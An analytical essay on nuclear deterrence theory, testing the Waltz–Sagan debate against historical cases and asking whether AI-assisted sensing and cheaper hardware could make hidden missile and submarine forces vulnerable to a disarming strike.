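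Bailo and Goldsmith tested the *stability-instability paradox*, the idea that states which are confident of avoiding nuclear war feel freer to fight smaller ones. To estimate what would have happened without nuclear weapons, they built a comparison case for each of three nuclear rivalries. Each case was a weighted mixture of other pairs of states whose conflicts had followed a similar course before both rivals had nuclear weapons. They then compared the real pair with this mixture in later years.

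India and Pakistan fought more than their twin after 1990, as the paradox predicts. China and India fought less than theirs, and the United States and North Korea showed no clear increase. The prediction held for only one of the three pairs, which is weak support for a general law. Conflict is also so rare that a twin can match the real pair only loosely. The data end ten years before the 2020 clash in the Galwan Valley, in which Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another.

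Looking at all wars, rather than only those between nuclear states, does not solve the problem. Aaron Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) examines 95 wars from 1823 to 2003. Only a few were very large, and he found that the present pattern would have to last nearly 100 more years before anyone could distinguish it from luck. He accepts that there are substantial reasons to believe in a real trend towards peace, but the war statistics cannot yet confirm it. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of prediction methods, cites a stronger finding by Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically. It also quotes an earlier author who marvelled at nearly forty years of peace when a new war had just begun.

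The same caution applies to nuclear war. Steward argues that the record is consistent with an average of one nuclear war every hundred years. If the chance had been 1 per cent a year since the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949, there would still have been a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. The long peace is therefore consistent with Waltz's theory and with several less comforting ones.

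### Three fights between nuclear states

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on an island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. Clashes continued along the border until late summer, when the two governments agreed to talk. China had tested its first bomb less than five years before and could do little harm to Moscow, so its attack hardly fits Waltz's expectation that weak nuclear states would be especially cautious. *The Shadow of the Conventional Past* points instead to Soviet restraint, noting that Moscow did not exploit its nuclear advantage in the fighting, though it did consider a strike on China's nuclear sites.

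Nuclear weapons may not have caused the clashes between the Soviet Union and China. Bailo and Goldsmith observe that the two countries had little conflict from 1949 to 1964, when only the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and much more once China had them too. But their alliance had broken down by then for political reasons, and the conflict subsided after about two decades, while both countries still had nuclear weapons.

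Kargil is a more serious case. In May 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Indian intelligence discovered Pakistani troops on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. Indian soldiers and jets attacked their mountain positions for almost two months. Over 1,000 soldiers died. In July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington and promised to withdraw.

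Sagan sees Kargil as proof that nuclear states can fight wars, and he especially blames the Pakistani army. Its leaders apparently believed the nuclear balance allowed them to take ground in Kashmir with impunity. At the height of the fighting they insisted there was no chance of a full-scale war, while Sharif said he was trying to avoid a nuclear one. India was preparing tanks and artillery for an offensive, and its prime minister told the Americans he might have to order attacks into Pakistan. Pakistan's foreign secretary warned that his country would use any weapon it had to defend its territory. Sagan worries most that each side came away convinced the other would back down next time if it faced enough resolve.

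Waltz replied in the 2003 edition of their debate that deterrence still limits the violence in disputed areas. Indian forces stayed on their own side of the line, even though crossing it would have made their task easier. Sagan accepts that nuclear weapons made both governments cautious about using conventional force. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, considers nuclear deterrence the most convincing explanation for why the war did not spread.

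It is less certain that fear of Pakistan's bomb held India back. V. P. Malik, who commanded the Indian army at the time, said that India's leaders were mainly concerned about world opinion. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly rejects this. He infers that the nuclear danger must have been the main reason, because the public was angry, an election was coming and the government had few qualms about force. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the evidence can settle the matter. Pakistan's motives are also in dispute, and War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* argues that the bomb was not what encouraged Pakistan's army to go into Kargil. Waltz's supporters and critics therefore both rely on guesses about motives, although the army's confidence during the fighting is at least some evidence for Sagan.

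The fighting of May 2025 went further in one respect. After gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan, which denied any part in the attack. On 7 May India struck what it called terrorist camps, some of them in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Over four days the two countries attacked each other with aircraft, missiles, drones and artillery. India also hit several Pakistani air bases, including one near Rawalpindi, not far from the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons. A ceasefire followed on 10 May. President Trump claimed credit for it, while India said the two militaries had arranged it directly.

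A 2026 Nautilus Institute report on escalation between India and Pakistan says that nuclear deterrence undoubtedly helped prevent a full-scale conflict. Far fewer people died than at Kargil, and neither army tried to take territory, so Waltz's prediction still stands. But his answer on Kargil depended on a distinction between disputed land, where limited fighting was possible, and the heartland, where an attack would be too dangerous, and in 2025 India bombed Pakistan's heartland. Although the fighting ended up limited, a Pakistani officer who saw missiles landing near the nuclear headquarters could not have been sure at the time that India's aims were.

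### Why the superpowers kept building

Waltz's prediction about arms races was less accurate. The American stockpile reached about 31,000 warheads in the late 1960s, and the Soviet one reached about 40,000 in the 1980s. Most of these warheads were unnecessary by Waltz's reasoning. He found the build-up puzzling and looked for its causes in domestic politics.

In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that the arms race was not puzzling, because governments could never be sure how many weapons would survive an attack or how much damage would be enough to deter one. A stalemate could also end if one side got better at finding and destroying the other's forces. Each superpower therefore had reason to seek a way out of the stalemate and to fear that its rival would find one first. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise traces the race to the fear that superiority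 would bring a huge strategic advantage.

Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) covers the second half of the Cold War, when the stalemate should have been most obvious. Green argues that American leaders still considered the nuclear balance delicate and expected an advantage to bring political benefits even in peacetime, such as more confident allies. Arms control limits on numbers could shift the competition towards accuracy and other technology, where the United States was stronger, rather than end it. Some of the effort worked. In the early 1970s, according to Sagan, the US Navy could keep an attack submarine behind each Soviet missile submarine on patrol in the Pacific.

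Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, calls this line of thought the nuclear competition school. It holds that a favourable balance lowers the expected damage from a nuclear war and so affects deterrence and the outcome of crises. Suppose that counterforce could reduce the loss from retaliation from 1,000 times the gain to 100 times. The deterrence threshold would rise from 0.1 to about 1 per cent. An attacker would still need to be about 99 per cent sure of escaping retaliation, so attacking for gain would hardly ever be worthwhile. The school's claim is stronger when a leader believes that war is coming anyway, because the same 90 per cent reduction in damage could save most of his country's cities. The National Interest reports that Eisenhower and Kennedy took this possibility seriously, and that a nuclear attack might have seemed the least bad option in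 a showdown over Berlin while America could still avoid massive destruction by striking first.

A defender of Waltz can answer that all this effort achieved very little. *The Shadow of the Conventional Past* notes that the United States had 11 times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1962 but could not gain much from the advantage. The Soviet missiles did leave Cuba, however, and members of the competition school think American superiority helped. Most nuclear states have also behaved much as Waltz recommended. Britain, France, India, Pakistan and Israel have never tried to match the superpowers' arsenals, and China was content with a small one for decades. China's present build-up is harder for Waltz to explain, particularly if it is meant to ensure that enough missiles would survive an American attack and get past American defences.

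Waltz attributes the superpowers' build-up of tens of thousands of unneeded weapons to domestic politics. Sagan argues that domestic politics might also lead governments to handle those weapons badly. Waltz can reply that buying too many missiles is a much safer mistake than starting a nuclear war, and that leaders may well be careless about the first and careful about the second. This reply is fair as long as the extra missiles are merely useless, but missiles accurate enough to destroy silos also give the other side a reason to fire early in a crisis.

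Neither superpower used its nuclear weapons against the other, and by the later Cold War neither could count on a disarming strike. Both spent heavily to maintain this stalemate by hardening silos, making submarines quieter and putting missiles on trucks and trains, so the record does not show that it would have lasted without that effort. A state that stopped this work could have lost its ability to retaliate after such a strike, even if it had kept all its warheads until then.

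## Whether states build forces that survive attack

Waltz's first condition is that enough of a state's nuclear weapons survive an attack to retaliate, and he thought almost any state could meet it. In 1981 he argued that deterrent forces are seldom delicate "because no state wants delicate forces" and because sturdy ones are easy to build. Warheads are fairly small and light, so a state can hide and move them. Early in the nuclear age, people worried that someone might put a bomb in a packing box in a ship's hold, and later that terrorists would steal warheads and hide them. Waltz asked why governments could not hide warheads if terrorists were thought able to.

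Waltz did not expect delivering a bomb to be difficult either. A state could buy suitable aircraft or missiles, drive a bomb over the border in a truck, or attack a port from a small boat. According to The National Interest, he wrote in a later edition of the debate that even "weak and poor states" could "easily" build small forces that would survive an attack.

Waltz's main argument is that an attacker would have to know a lot to disarm a state with even a few warheads. It would need to know how many there are, where each one is, and that nobody will move or fire them before the attack arrives. It would also have to be sure that this information is correct. Waltz suggested that a small nuclear state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, and let its rivals think it had more. He pointed out that Egypt could not tell whether Israel had zero, ten or twenty warheads. Even if Egypt knew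 Israel had none, it would not know how many days Israel needed to assemble a bomb from parts it already had.

Hiding weapons protects them much better than adding dummies. An attacker that can see twenty launchers and has a hundred warheads to spare can destroy all twenty, including any dummies. Waltz's case therefore depends mostly on concealment and the attacker's doubt about whether it has found every weapon.

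### Wohlstetter's hurdles

Two decades earlier, Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which did research under contract to the US Air Force, had been much less optimistic. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) disputed the common belief that two states with nuclear weapons automatically deter each other. He argued that deterrence depends on the forces a state would have left after an attack, and on whether it could use them.

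He listed six hurdles for any second-strike force. The state must be able to afford the weapons and operate them safely in peacetime. The weapons must then survive the attack, receive an order to fire, have enough fuel to reach the enemy, get past air defences, and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation. A weapon is useless if it fails at any of these, and one with a 70 per cent chance at each of the last five would have only about a 17 per cent chance of clearing them all.

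Wohlstetter tested the optimists' view on an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that a Soviet attack would still be folly if the Soviet Union had 10,000 nuclear missiles and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter assumed that each bomber had its own base and an extremely strong shelter, and still put its chance of surviving at about one in a million. Leaving aside any bombers in the air, the chance that at least one of the ten would survive is about one in 100,000. That is a hundredth of the roughly one-in-1,000 chance needed to deter an attacker who would lose a thousand times what he hoped to gain.

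Keeping bombers in the air did not make the American force safe from attack. In 1956 the average bomber flew 31 hours a month, about 4 per cent of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs, though many people believed that a third of the force was always flying and ready for combat. Spreading the bombers over more bases did not protect them either, because a squadron cost far more to keep than to destroy. A squadron and its tankers might cost $500 million over five years, while one Soviet missile that could destroy it cost perhaps $16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

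Rovere's bombers were at known airfields, whereas Waltz's ten weapons are hidden, so Wohlstetter and Waltz could each be right about the example he discussed. They disagree more directly about uncertainty, which Waltz relies on to deter attack. Wohlstetter warned Americans not to assume that the enemy was as unsure as they were about how many American bombers would survive, because an attacker can watch a force for months and choose the day when it is least ready.

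They also disagreed about whether Soviet leaders might ever want to strike first. Wohlstetter noted that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, and he thought its leaders might one day expect to lose considerably fewer in a nuclear war. He argued that striking first might look like the smaller risk if they faced a disastrous defeat in a peripheral war, a revolt spreading from Eastern Europe, or an American attack. Waltz asked how defeat in a peripheral war could be disastrous, and how a nuclear strike on the United States would save a regime from a revolt. Waltz has the stronger argument here, though he accepted that fear of an imminent American attack was a different matter.

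Wohlstetter thought deterrence was possible. Bombers and missiles are far easier to protect than cities, and he expected that a mixture of shelters, dispersal and mobility could preserve a powerful force if a government kept working at it. The danger he feared for the 1960s was slow to arrive because the Soviet Union built long-range missiles more slowly than Americans had expected. By the time it caught up, the United States had missile submarines and hardened silos. Wohlstetter could fairly say that he had been asking for this kind of effort.

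### Why a military might not protect its own weapons

Waltz assumes that a state will build forces that can survive an attack because doing so is obviously in its interest. Sagan asks whether the people who have to do the work share that interest. He relies on organization theory, the study of how large bodies such as companies, hospitals and armies make decisions.

One of its main ideas is limited (or "bounded") rationality. People in a large organization can't work out every decision afresh, so they follow rules and routines, and they often settle for the first option that seems good enough. They look for trouble where their training and experience have taught them to look. They are also prone to *goal displacement*, which means pursuing a convenient measure of success and losing sight of its purpose. For instance, a bomber command that judges itself by how many aircraft are ready to fly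 may keep improving that number even if a surprise raid would destroy them all on the ground.

Organization theorists also expect rivalry between units. The sociologist Charles Perrow observed that sales and production conflict in all firms, and Sagan finds similar conflict in armed forces, where crews, commanders and whole services have their own interests. A navy may act sensibly to protect its budget and still leave the country less safe. Sagan distinguishes this problem from the older objection that some leaders are too foolish or unstable for deterrence to work, since it can arise even when everyone involved is sane and competent.

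From these ideas he derives five reasons why a military left to itself may neglect the survival of its nuclear weapons:

1. Concrete shelters and missile-carrying trains use up money that could buy more missiles. In the 1980s, according to Sagan, the US Air Force leadership pressed hard for a bigger missile, the MX, but cared far less about whether any of the expensive schemes for protecting it went ahead.
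2. Protecting weapons often requires new units and new kinds of work, and officers tend to defend the traditional ones.
3. Officers who plan to strike first or to launch on warning see little need for weapons that can survive an attack.
4. Routines leave *signatures*, visible patterns from which enemy intelligence can work out where a hidden unit is.
5. Organizations rarely examine a practice that seems to be working, so they may discover a weakness only after an enemy has exploited it.

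### American bombers, submarines and missiles

Sagan starts with the United States because it should be a hard case for his argument. Its officers are highly professional and civilian control is strong, so if the problem appears there, he expects it to be worse elsewhere.

In the 1950s Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bomber force, planned to send its nuclear bombers to bases around the edge of the Soviet Union in a crisis. Sagan traces this plan to routines from the Second World War, when nobody had been able to bomb the air force's long-range bomber bases. Regulations made the bases more vulnerable by requiring buildings to be close together, which saved money on pipes and roads. Wohlstetter estimated that the Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power to these bases as to targets in the United States, with more than twice the accuracy.

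When RAND analysts pointed out the danger, SAC resisted. Its officers feared more interference in their work, embarrassment in front of Congress, and damage to their units' morale. The analysts succeeded only by going around SAC and briefing senior air force leaders. The air force then based the bombers at home and used the overseas fields mainly for refuelling.

The vulnerability of Strategic Air Command's (SAC) bases is the best American example against Waltz, because airfields are large and do not move, so an attacker would not have had to search for them. Fewer than 40 of SAC's airfields were in other NATO countries, if Wohlstetter's correction of a journalist's figure of 400 is right. But the air force was paying for RAND's research, so it had in effect hired its own critic. Waltz could reply that the United States corrected the problem, although Sagan is right that SAC did not do so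 on its own.

The navy was slow to accept Polaris, the first American submarine-launched ballistic missile, though missile submarines later became the safest part of the American nuclear force. Navy leaders feared that Polaris would take money from traditional ships, and they wanted Strategic Air Command (SAC) to pay for missiles at sea. Even submariners were unenthusiastic, because they thought submarines were for sinking ships with torpedoes. Polaris's supporters inside the navy had to seek backing from the Killian Committee, a group of civilians from outside the service. The air force was just as attached to its bombers. In 1956 Curtis LeMay, the general who ran SAC, ranked the intercontinental missile sixth among the air force's weapons, below four new aircraft and a cruise missile. Sagan reports that the intercontinental missile was properly funded only after the committee intervened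 and civilian officials threatened to give the programme to a separate agency.

These two cases are weaker evidence against Waltz because they concern delay. The navy's reluctance did not leave the United States open to a disarming strike, and the country had both weapons within a few years. Nobody can know whether the weapons would have come much later, or at all, without the outsiders. Still, Waltz's claim that no state wants delicate forces would not lead a reader to expect that the people responsible for the sturdiest forces might try to avoid building them.

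### Fences, curves and a sign on the beach

The Soviet examples mostly concern signatures. In 1962 the Soviet leadership badly wanted to keep its missiles in Cuba secret. But the crews laid out the air defence batteries in the same Star of David pattern they used at home, and the missile pads had slash marks that American analysts knew from photographs of the Soviet Union. Soviet missile silos each had three security fences and an entry road with curves wide enough for a long missile. Sagan accepts that the fences made theft and sabotage harder and the roads made transport easier, but both also helped American photo-interpreters find the silos.

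Finding an enemy's missiles does not always make a disarming strike safe. The Americans found the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but their air force would not promise to destroy them all. Silos are built to survive attack even if the enemy knows where they are, because they rely mainly on concrete rather than secrecy for protection.

The third Soviet example is more serious, because a missile submarine has no such second line of protection. In the early 1970s an undersea cable in the Sea of Okhotsk carried messages to the submarine base at Petropavlovsk. The Soviet navy left many of them unencrypted because it assumed that the Americans could not get into waters so close to home. It had also put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen "do not anchor, cable here". The crew of the submarine USS *Halibut* easily found the cable and tapped it. The United States learned when and where the missile submarines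 would be on patrol, which allowed American attack submarines to follow them in the Pacific. According to Sagan, the Soviet General Staff kept using the cable until an American spy told Moscow about the operation.

The United States still could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, which had hundreds of silos, bombers, and another submarine fleet in the north. Waltz's conclusion holds here because the Soviet arsenal was large and varied, which does little to support his view that ten well-hidden weapons are enough. Britain now keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so it would have no other nuclear forces to rely on if a rival learned their patrol routes.

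### China's delay and Egypt's breakfast

China tested its first bomb in 1964 but, according to Sagan, had no secure second-strike force until the early 1980s. It deployed mobile, concealed intermediate-range missiles in 1980, intercontinental missiles in 1981 and submarine-launched missiles in 1982–83. American intelligence had expected the intercontinental missiles by 1975. The Soviet Union had made nuclear threats against China in 1969, so a lack of enemies does not explain the delay.

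Sagan acknowledges that technical problems and the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution explain some of the delay, but he adds that the officers in charge of the missiles kept asking for more and did little to protect those they had. China improved its camouflage and based missiles in caves only after Mao approved a weapons institute's report on deception in 1975. The army's influence also led China to give land-based missiles priority over submarines.

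A gap of about 16 years is hard to reconcile with the word "easily". But no one attacked China's nuclear forces during that time, even though they were weak. Waltz would say that a few missiles and some doubt about their location were enough to deter the Soviet Union. That may be so, but Sagan reports that Soviet leaders rejected an attack in 1969 partly because the United States had put its nuclear forces on alert. The American alert may therefore have protected China as much as its own missiles did.

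Egypt's air force in June 1967 is the clearest case of a force lost because of its routines. It had about twice as many bombers and fighters as Israel, and President Nasser said publicly that Israel's fear of them deterred war. But during the crisis the air force parked most of its planes in tight rows on the runways so they could launch more quickly. It expected any attack to come at dawn, so it flew patrols then and ended them at 7.30 every morning. The Israelis had noticed this and attacked at 7.45, when the patrol planes had landed to refuel and the crews were having breakfast. They destroyed nearly the whole force within hours.

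Israel could miss a few dozen planes and still succeed because they were conventional aircraft, but missing even one or two nuclear bombers could be disastrous for an attacker. The example still supports Wohlstetter's warning, because the Israelis knew exactly when to start the war, even if the Egyptians were unsure how it would go.

Sagan worries that newer nuclear states will make similar mistakes. In the early 1990s North Korea tried to hide nuclear waste at Yongbyon, but it had copied a Soviet storage design so closely that American intelligence recognized the pattern of round and square holes. This shows that buildings are hard to hide, but it is weak evidence about warheads that fit in a truck. Pakistan's missiles are a more relevant case. Indian intelligence worked out where Pakistan planned to deploy its M-11 missiles by spotting communication terminals nearby. At the Sargodha base,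 road crews had built wide turns outside special garages, like the turns that gave away the Soviet silos. Because mobile missiles can leave their garages, this pattern would help an attacker most in peacetime and much less in a crisis, after Pakistan had moved its launchers.

### What the attacker cannot be sure of

Waltz's general answer to all these cases is that an attacker must find all the weapons and know that it has found them all. Events in South Asia in 1990 support him. Jeffrey Lewis and Ankit Panda recount in *How Much Is Enough?* that Pakistan feared an Indian attack on its main uranium enrichment plant and took steps to suggest that it might be dispersing nuclear weapons. Pakistan's scientists were not certain that their bombs would work when delivered. But neither country could verify what the other had, and India did not attack, so Pakistan's force may have deterred it despite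 those doubts.

Such ignorance may not last. Lewis and Panda observe that Indian surveillance and precision weapons have since improved enough to keep Pakistan anxious about whether its arsenal would survive. In the collection *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, Narang and Sagan list technologies that make arsenals vulnerable among the reasons deterrence is becoming more fragile. A review from NDU Press (2024) describes the book as a conscious update of Wohlstetter.

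Waltz's answer is also less reassuring if the weapons share a weakness. If the same engineers built ten hidden missile sites in the same way, an analyst who recognizes one may be able to recognize the rest, whereas an attacker who had to find each site separately would have a good chance of missing at least one. The Egyptian aircraft were at several bases, but the 7.30 landing left all of them exposed at the same time. An attacker still cannot be certain that no missile breaks the pattern. That doubt would deter a cautious leader, but he has less reason for it than if each weapon were hidden differently.

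A state may not know that its forces follow a pattern. Soviet road builders made wide curves because long missiles needed them, and had little reason to consider how the curves looked from above. An enemy that discovers such a pattern will keep quiet about it, as the Americans did about the cable. Secrecy also keeps out the kind of critics who helped the United States. Sagan expects new nuclear states to refuse even friendly American advice on protecting their weapons, for fear of revealing where they are weak. A state could therefore keep trusting its second-strike force for years after a rival had learned to find it. In Sagan's cases the rival needed a sharp-eyed photo-interpreter or a daring submarine crew, but AI might detect patterns too faint for any human analyst to notice.

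## Whether AI could find and destroy hidden forces

An attacker that wants to disarm a rival has to destroy every weapon that could retaliate. Let k be the probability that the attack destroys any particular weapon, and let N be the number of weapons. If success against one weapon has no bearing on success against the others, the probability that none survives is

k^N

or k multiplied by itself N times. At k = 0.9, an attack on ten weapons gets all of them only 35 per cent of the time. A much better attack, with k = 0.99, has about the same chance (37 per cent) against a hundred. An attacker who would lose a thousand times what he hoped to gain needs to be about 99.9 per cent sure of escaping retaliation, and against a hundred weapons this requires a k of about 0.99999, or one failure in 100,000. The 90 per cent of Soviet missiles that Kennedy's air force promised to destroy in Cuba in 1962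 was nowhere near enough.

A leader who could bear to lose a few cities would not need to destroy every weapon. With k at 0.99, the chance that at most three of a hundred weapons survive is about 98 per cent. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that specialists disagree about whether the difference between losing two cities and losing twenty should affect strategy. He considers this a political question that better technology cannot settle.

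The formula also holds only if failures are independent, and often they won't be. Suppose a new detection method would reveal either an entire fleet of submarines or none of it. If the attacker gives the method a 90 per cent chance of working, k is still 0.9 for each submarine, but the chance of finding all ten rises from 35 to 90 per cent. With a hundred submarines, it rises from about 1 in 38,000 to 90 per cent. The Egyptian air force lost its planes in 1967 because of a shared weakness of this kind.

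Even so, the attacker in this example should not attack, because there is a 10 per cent chance that the whole fleet survives, about a hundred times the deterrence threshold. He would have to be 99.9 per cent sure of the method before attacking, however many submarines there were. Building more submarines of the same type would therefore not help the victim much. A different kind of weapon would help more, because the attacker would need another method to find it. If he needs three independent methods and is 99 per cent sure of each, there is a 3 per cent chance that at least one fails.

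### Silos

Satellites can already find missile silos, so AI has little to add to the search. Whether a missile in a silo survives depends on how close the incoming warhead lands. Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that more accurate weapons and better sensors were making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. They wrote several years before the present generation of AI, so their case does not depend on it.

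*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their International Security summary of the article, reports that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. An attacker in 1985 would have needed about 25 warheads to match the chance that one had in 2017.

Even if each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, destroying every silo takes many warheads. If misses are independent, two warheads per silo raise k to 0.99, which gives only a 13 per cent chance of destroying all 200 silos in a large field. Six per silo would reduce the chance of any survivor to about 0.02 per cent, below the threshold. That would take 1,200 warheads, nearly a third of the American stockpile, and the calculation would not hold if all of them shared a fault. For each silo the victim adds, the attacker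 needs six more warheads. Lieber and Press similarly think arms control could become dangerous if it reduces the number of targets while the means of destroying them improve.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Govind Pimpale thinks future missiles could miss by only a few metres on average. An attacker could then use much smaller warheads with little or no fallout. He estimates that a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, a toll he considers within the range of wars that states are willing to start. If he is right, leaders would have one less reason to avoid a first strike, though they would still have to worry about the weapons it missed.

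The victim can also launch its silo missiles on warning. During the 1960s, Soviet missile crews cut their launch time from hours to minutes in a crisis. An attacker might try to hit the silos before the missiles leave, using submarine-launched missiles on low, fast paths, which Pimpale says could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. A state that has to fire early to save its silo missiles also fails Waltz's condition against early firing.

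### Mobile missiles

A missile truck cannot survive a nearby nuclear explosion, so its safety depends on the attacker not knowing where it is. Russia and China keep most of their missile trucks in known garrisons in peacetime, according to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* A surprise attack might therefore catch them there. In a crisis the trucks would scatter, and the attacker would have to search for them deep inside enemy territory.

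The American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Sensors have improved a lot since then. Radar satellites illuminate the ground with their own radio pulses, so they work at night and through cloud. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) concluded that advanced technology was giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack mobile nuclear forces.

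AI could help most with the images. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably collects more data than its analysts can digest, and China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training a recognition system. Faster recognition matters because a launcher keeps moving after the satellite has seen it. Suppose it drives at 60 kilometres an hour. After half an hour it could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. After ten minutes the area is only about 310. (A truck has to stay on usable ground, so the attacker might not have to hit all of it.)

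The delay includes the flight time of the attacking missile. Even if an AI system recognized every launcher instantly, the launchers would have half an hour to drive away from a missile fired from another continent, unless the attacker could redirect it in flight. The attacker could shorten the delay by firing from submarines close to the coast. The defender could respond with faster trucks, and doubling their speed would quadruple the area they could reach in the same time.

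Other countermeasures are simpler. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared on the podcast with Winter-Levy, suggests decoy trucks and netting over the roads. Pimpale would add tunnels of metal mesh to block radar, covered with cloth to block cameras, and he thinks a state could put up such defences within months. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li studied how China's DF-31 missiles would fare against proposed American radar satellites. He could not guarantee that the missiles would survive, given the size of the American arsenal, but doubted that the satellites could follow them continuously if China took fairly simple precautions.

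MacDonald (2021) simulated the search in more detail in *Hide and Seek*. He found that a radar system able to track launchers would need 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that countermeasures that were cheap or already available could defeat it. If hardware becomes much cheaper, as Pimpale expects, the cost might fall to perhaps tens of billions. But that would do little about the countermeasures, because the radar on a cheaper satellite still couldn't penetrate metal mesh.

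Pimpale's better argument is that a state that keeps improving its tunnels and shelters may end up with something like the fixed shelter networks that the United States considered for the MX missile in the 1980s and abandoned. Individual launchers might survive, but the state would have lost the low cost and mobility that made trucks attractive. Pakistan might be unable to afford a network that China could.

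### Submarines

Missile submarines are harder to find than trucks because seawater blocks radar and light, and a submarine may stay under for months. Yet the US Navy was good at finding Soviet ones, as *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes. Sound slows down as water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises. The layer where sound is slowest traps it and carries it for hundreds of miles. The Americans put a network of underwater microphones there to get a submarine's rough position, then sent aircraft and attack submarines to locate it more precisely. Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines carrying them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the Americans were listening.

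In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with Soviet submarines they were following. Long and Green conclude that second-strike forces were far more vulnerable than most analysts believed, though they take no position on whether a disarming strike would have worked. Pimpale quotes an American admiral from the mid-1980s who said of the Soviet submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

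Pimpale thinks the United States has probably lost this ability. Russian and Chinese submarines now patrol near home, in waters their navies protect. Submarines have also become quieter, and shipping has made the oceans noisier. American submarines are even harder to find because they spread out across the deep ocean. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Snyder and Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking the American fleet was vulnerable.

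Pimpale goes through the sensors that might change this. None would be enough alone.

| Sensor | What it picks up | Main limit | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar | The submarine's noise | The ocean's own noise | Quieter running, recorded submarine sounds |
| Active sonar | An echo from the hull | Range of roughly 50–100 km, and the pulse gives away the searcher | Avoiding the searching ship |
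| Magnetic detector | The metal hull's magnetic field | A few hundred metres, or about 6 km with superconducting detectors | Decoys, less magnetic hulls |
| Radar satellite | The wake at the surface | Weak signal from deep or slow submarines, no view through sea ice | Going deeper and slower |
| Laser satellite | Light reflected from the hull | Depth of about 200 m, no view through cloud or ice | Going deeper, patrolling under cloud or ice |
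| Underwater drone | A submarine that another sensor has found | Limited power and endurance | Passing friendly warships that can detect the drone |

Better research might greatly reduce the number of magnetic detectors needed to watch the ocean. A detector with a range of 6 kilometres covers about 113 square kilometres, so watching 26 million square kilometres would take at least 230,000 of them. The magnetic field they detect weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector a thousand times as sensitive would have only ten times the range. But it would cover a hundred times the area, reducing the number needed to about 2,300. Such an improvement would not have to break any law of physics, though background noise might prevent it.

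Laser satellites need clear weather to find submarines, and Pimpale suggests that an attacker could wait for it. But if ten submarines were in ten separate areas, each independently clear half the time, all ten areas would be clear at once only about one time in a thousand.

AI's most likely contribution is *data fusion*, or combining weak clues from many sensors. Suppose ten submarines are hidden in those 26 million square kilometres. The odds that any given square kilometre holds one are about 1 to 2.6 million. A radar trace that is ten times as likely over a submarine as over empty water improves the odds to 1 to 260,000, which is still useless. Six independent clues of that strength would improve them to 1 to 2.6, and the attacker could then send a drone to look. A system that recovers clues that human analysts would discard could therefore make a large difference. But the calculation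 assumes the clues are independent, and they may not be, because one good decoy might produce all six.

AI can help build that decoy. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes underwater drones that could adjust their signatures to imitate a missile submarine, and fake images that a defender might insert into an enemy's satellite feed. Winter-Levy also cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right about technology in general, but replies that one side might benefit from it many years before the other.

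Superhuman AI might also discover a detection method that nobody has planned for, and defenders cannot prepare decoys against a sensor they have not imagined. One possibility is detecting the neutrinos from a submarine's reactor, which emits perhaps a billion billion of them a second. No shield can stop them, but they pass through detectors almost as easily. Japan's Super-Kamiokande detector holds about 50,000 tons of water, so a detector like it would be hard to take to sea. Pimpale is somewhat optimistic that a speculative quantum effect could shrink such detectors enormously, though he says nobody knows whether this is physically possible. It would be unwise to plan around it.

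### Cheaper hardware and the need for certainty

Pimpale mainly argues that states have been unable to disarm each other because doing everything required on a large enough scale was too expensive. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A state with a large AI lead could then build satellites, drones and missiles faster and more cheaply than its rival could build countermeasures.

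His evidence includes the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and similar work, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on producing and launching rockets. If AI did all the research, development and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting production and launch costs by about two-thirds to four-fifths.

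Some of that may be possible. Pimpale points out that a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But he admits that much manufacturing knowledge is unwritten, so AI may have trouble learning it. The accounts make large savings plausible but don't show that costs would fall tenfold.

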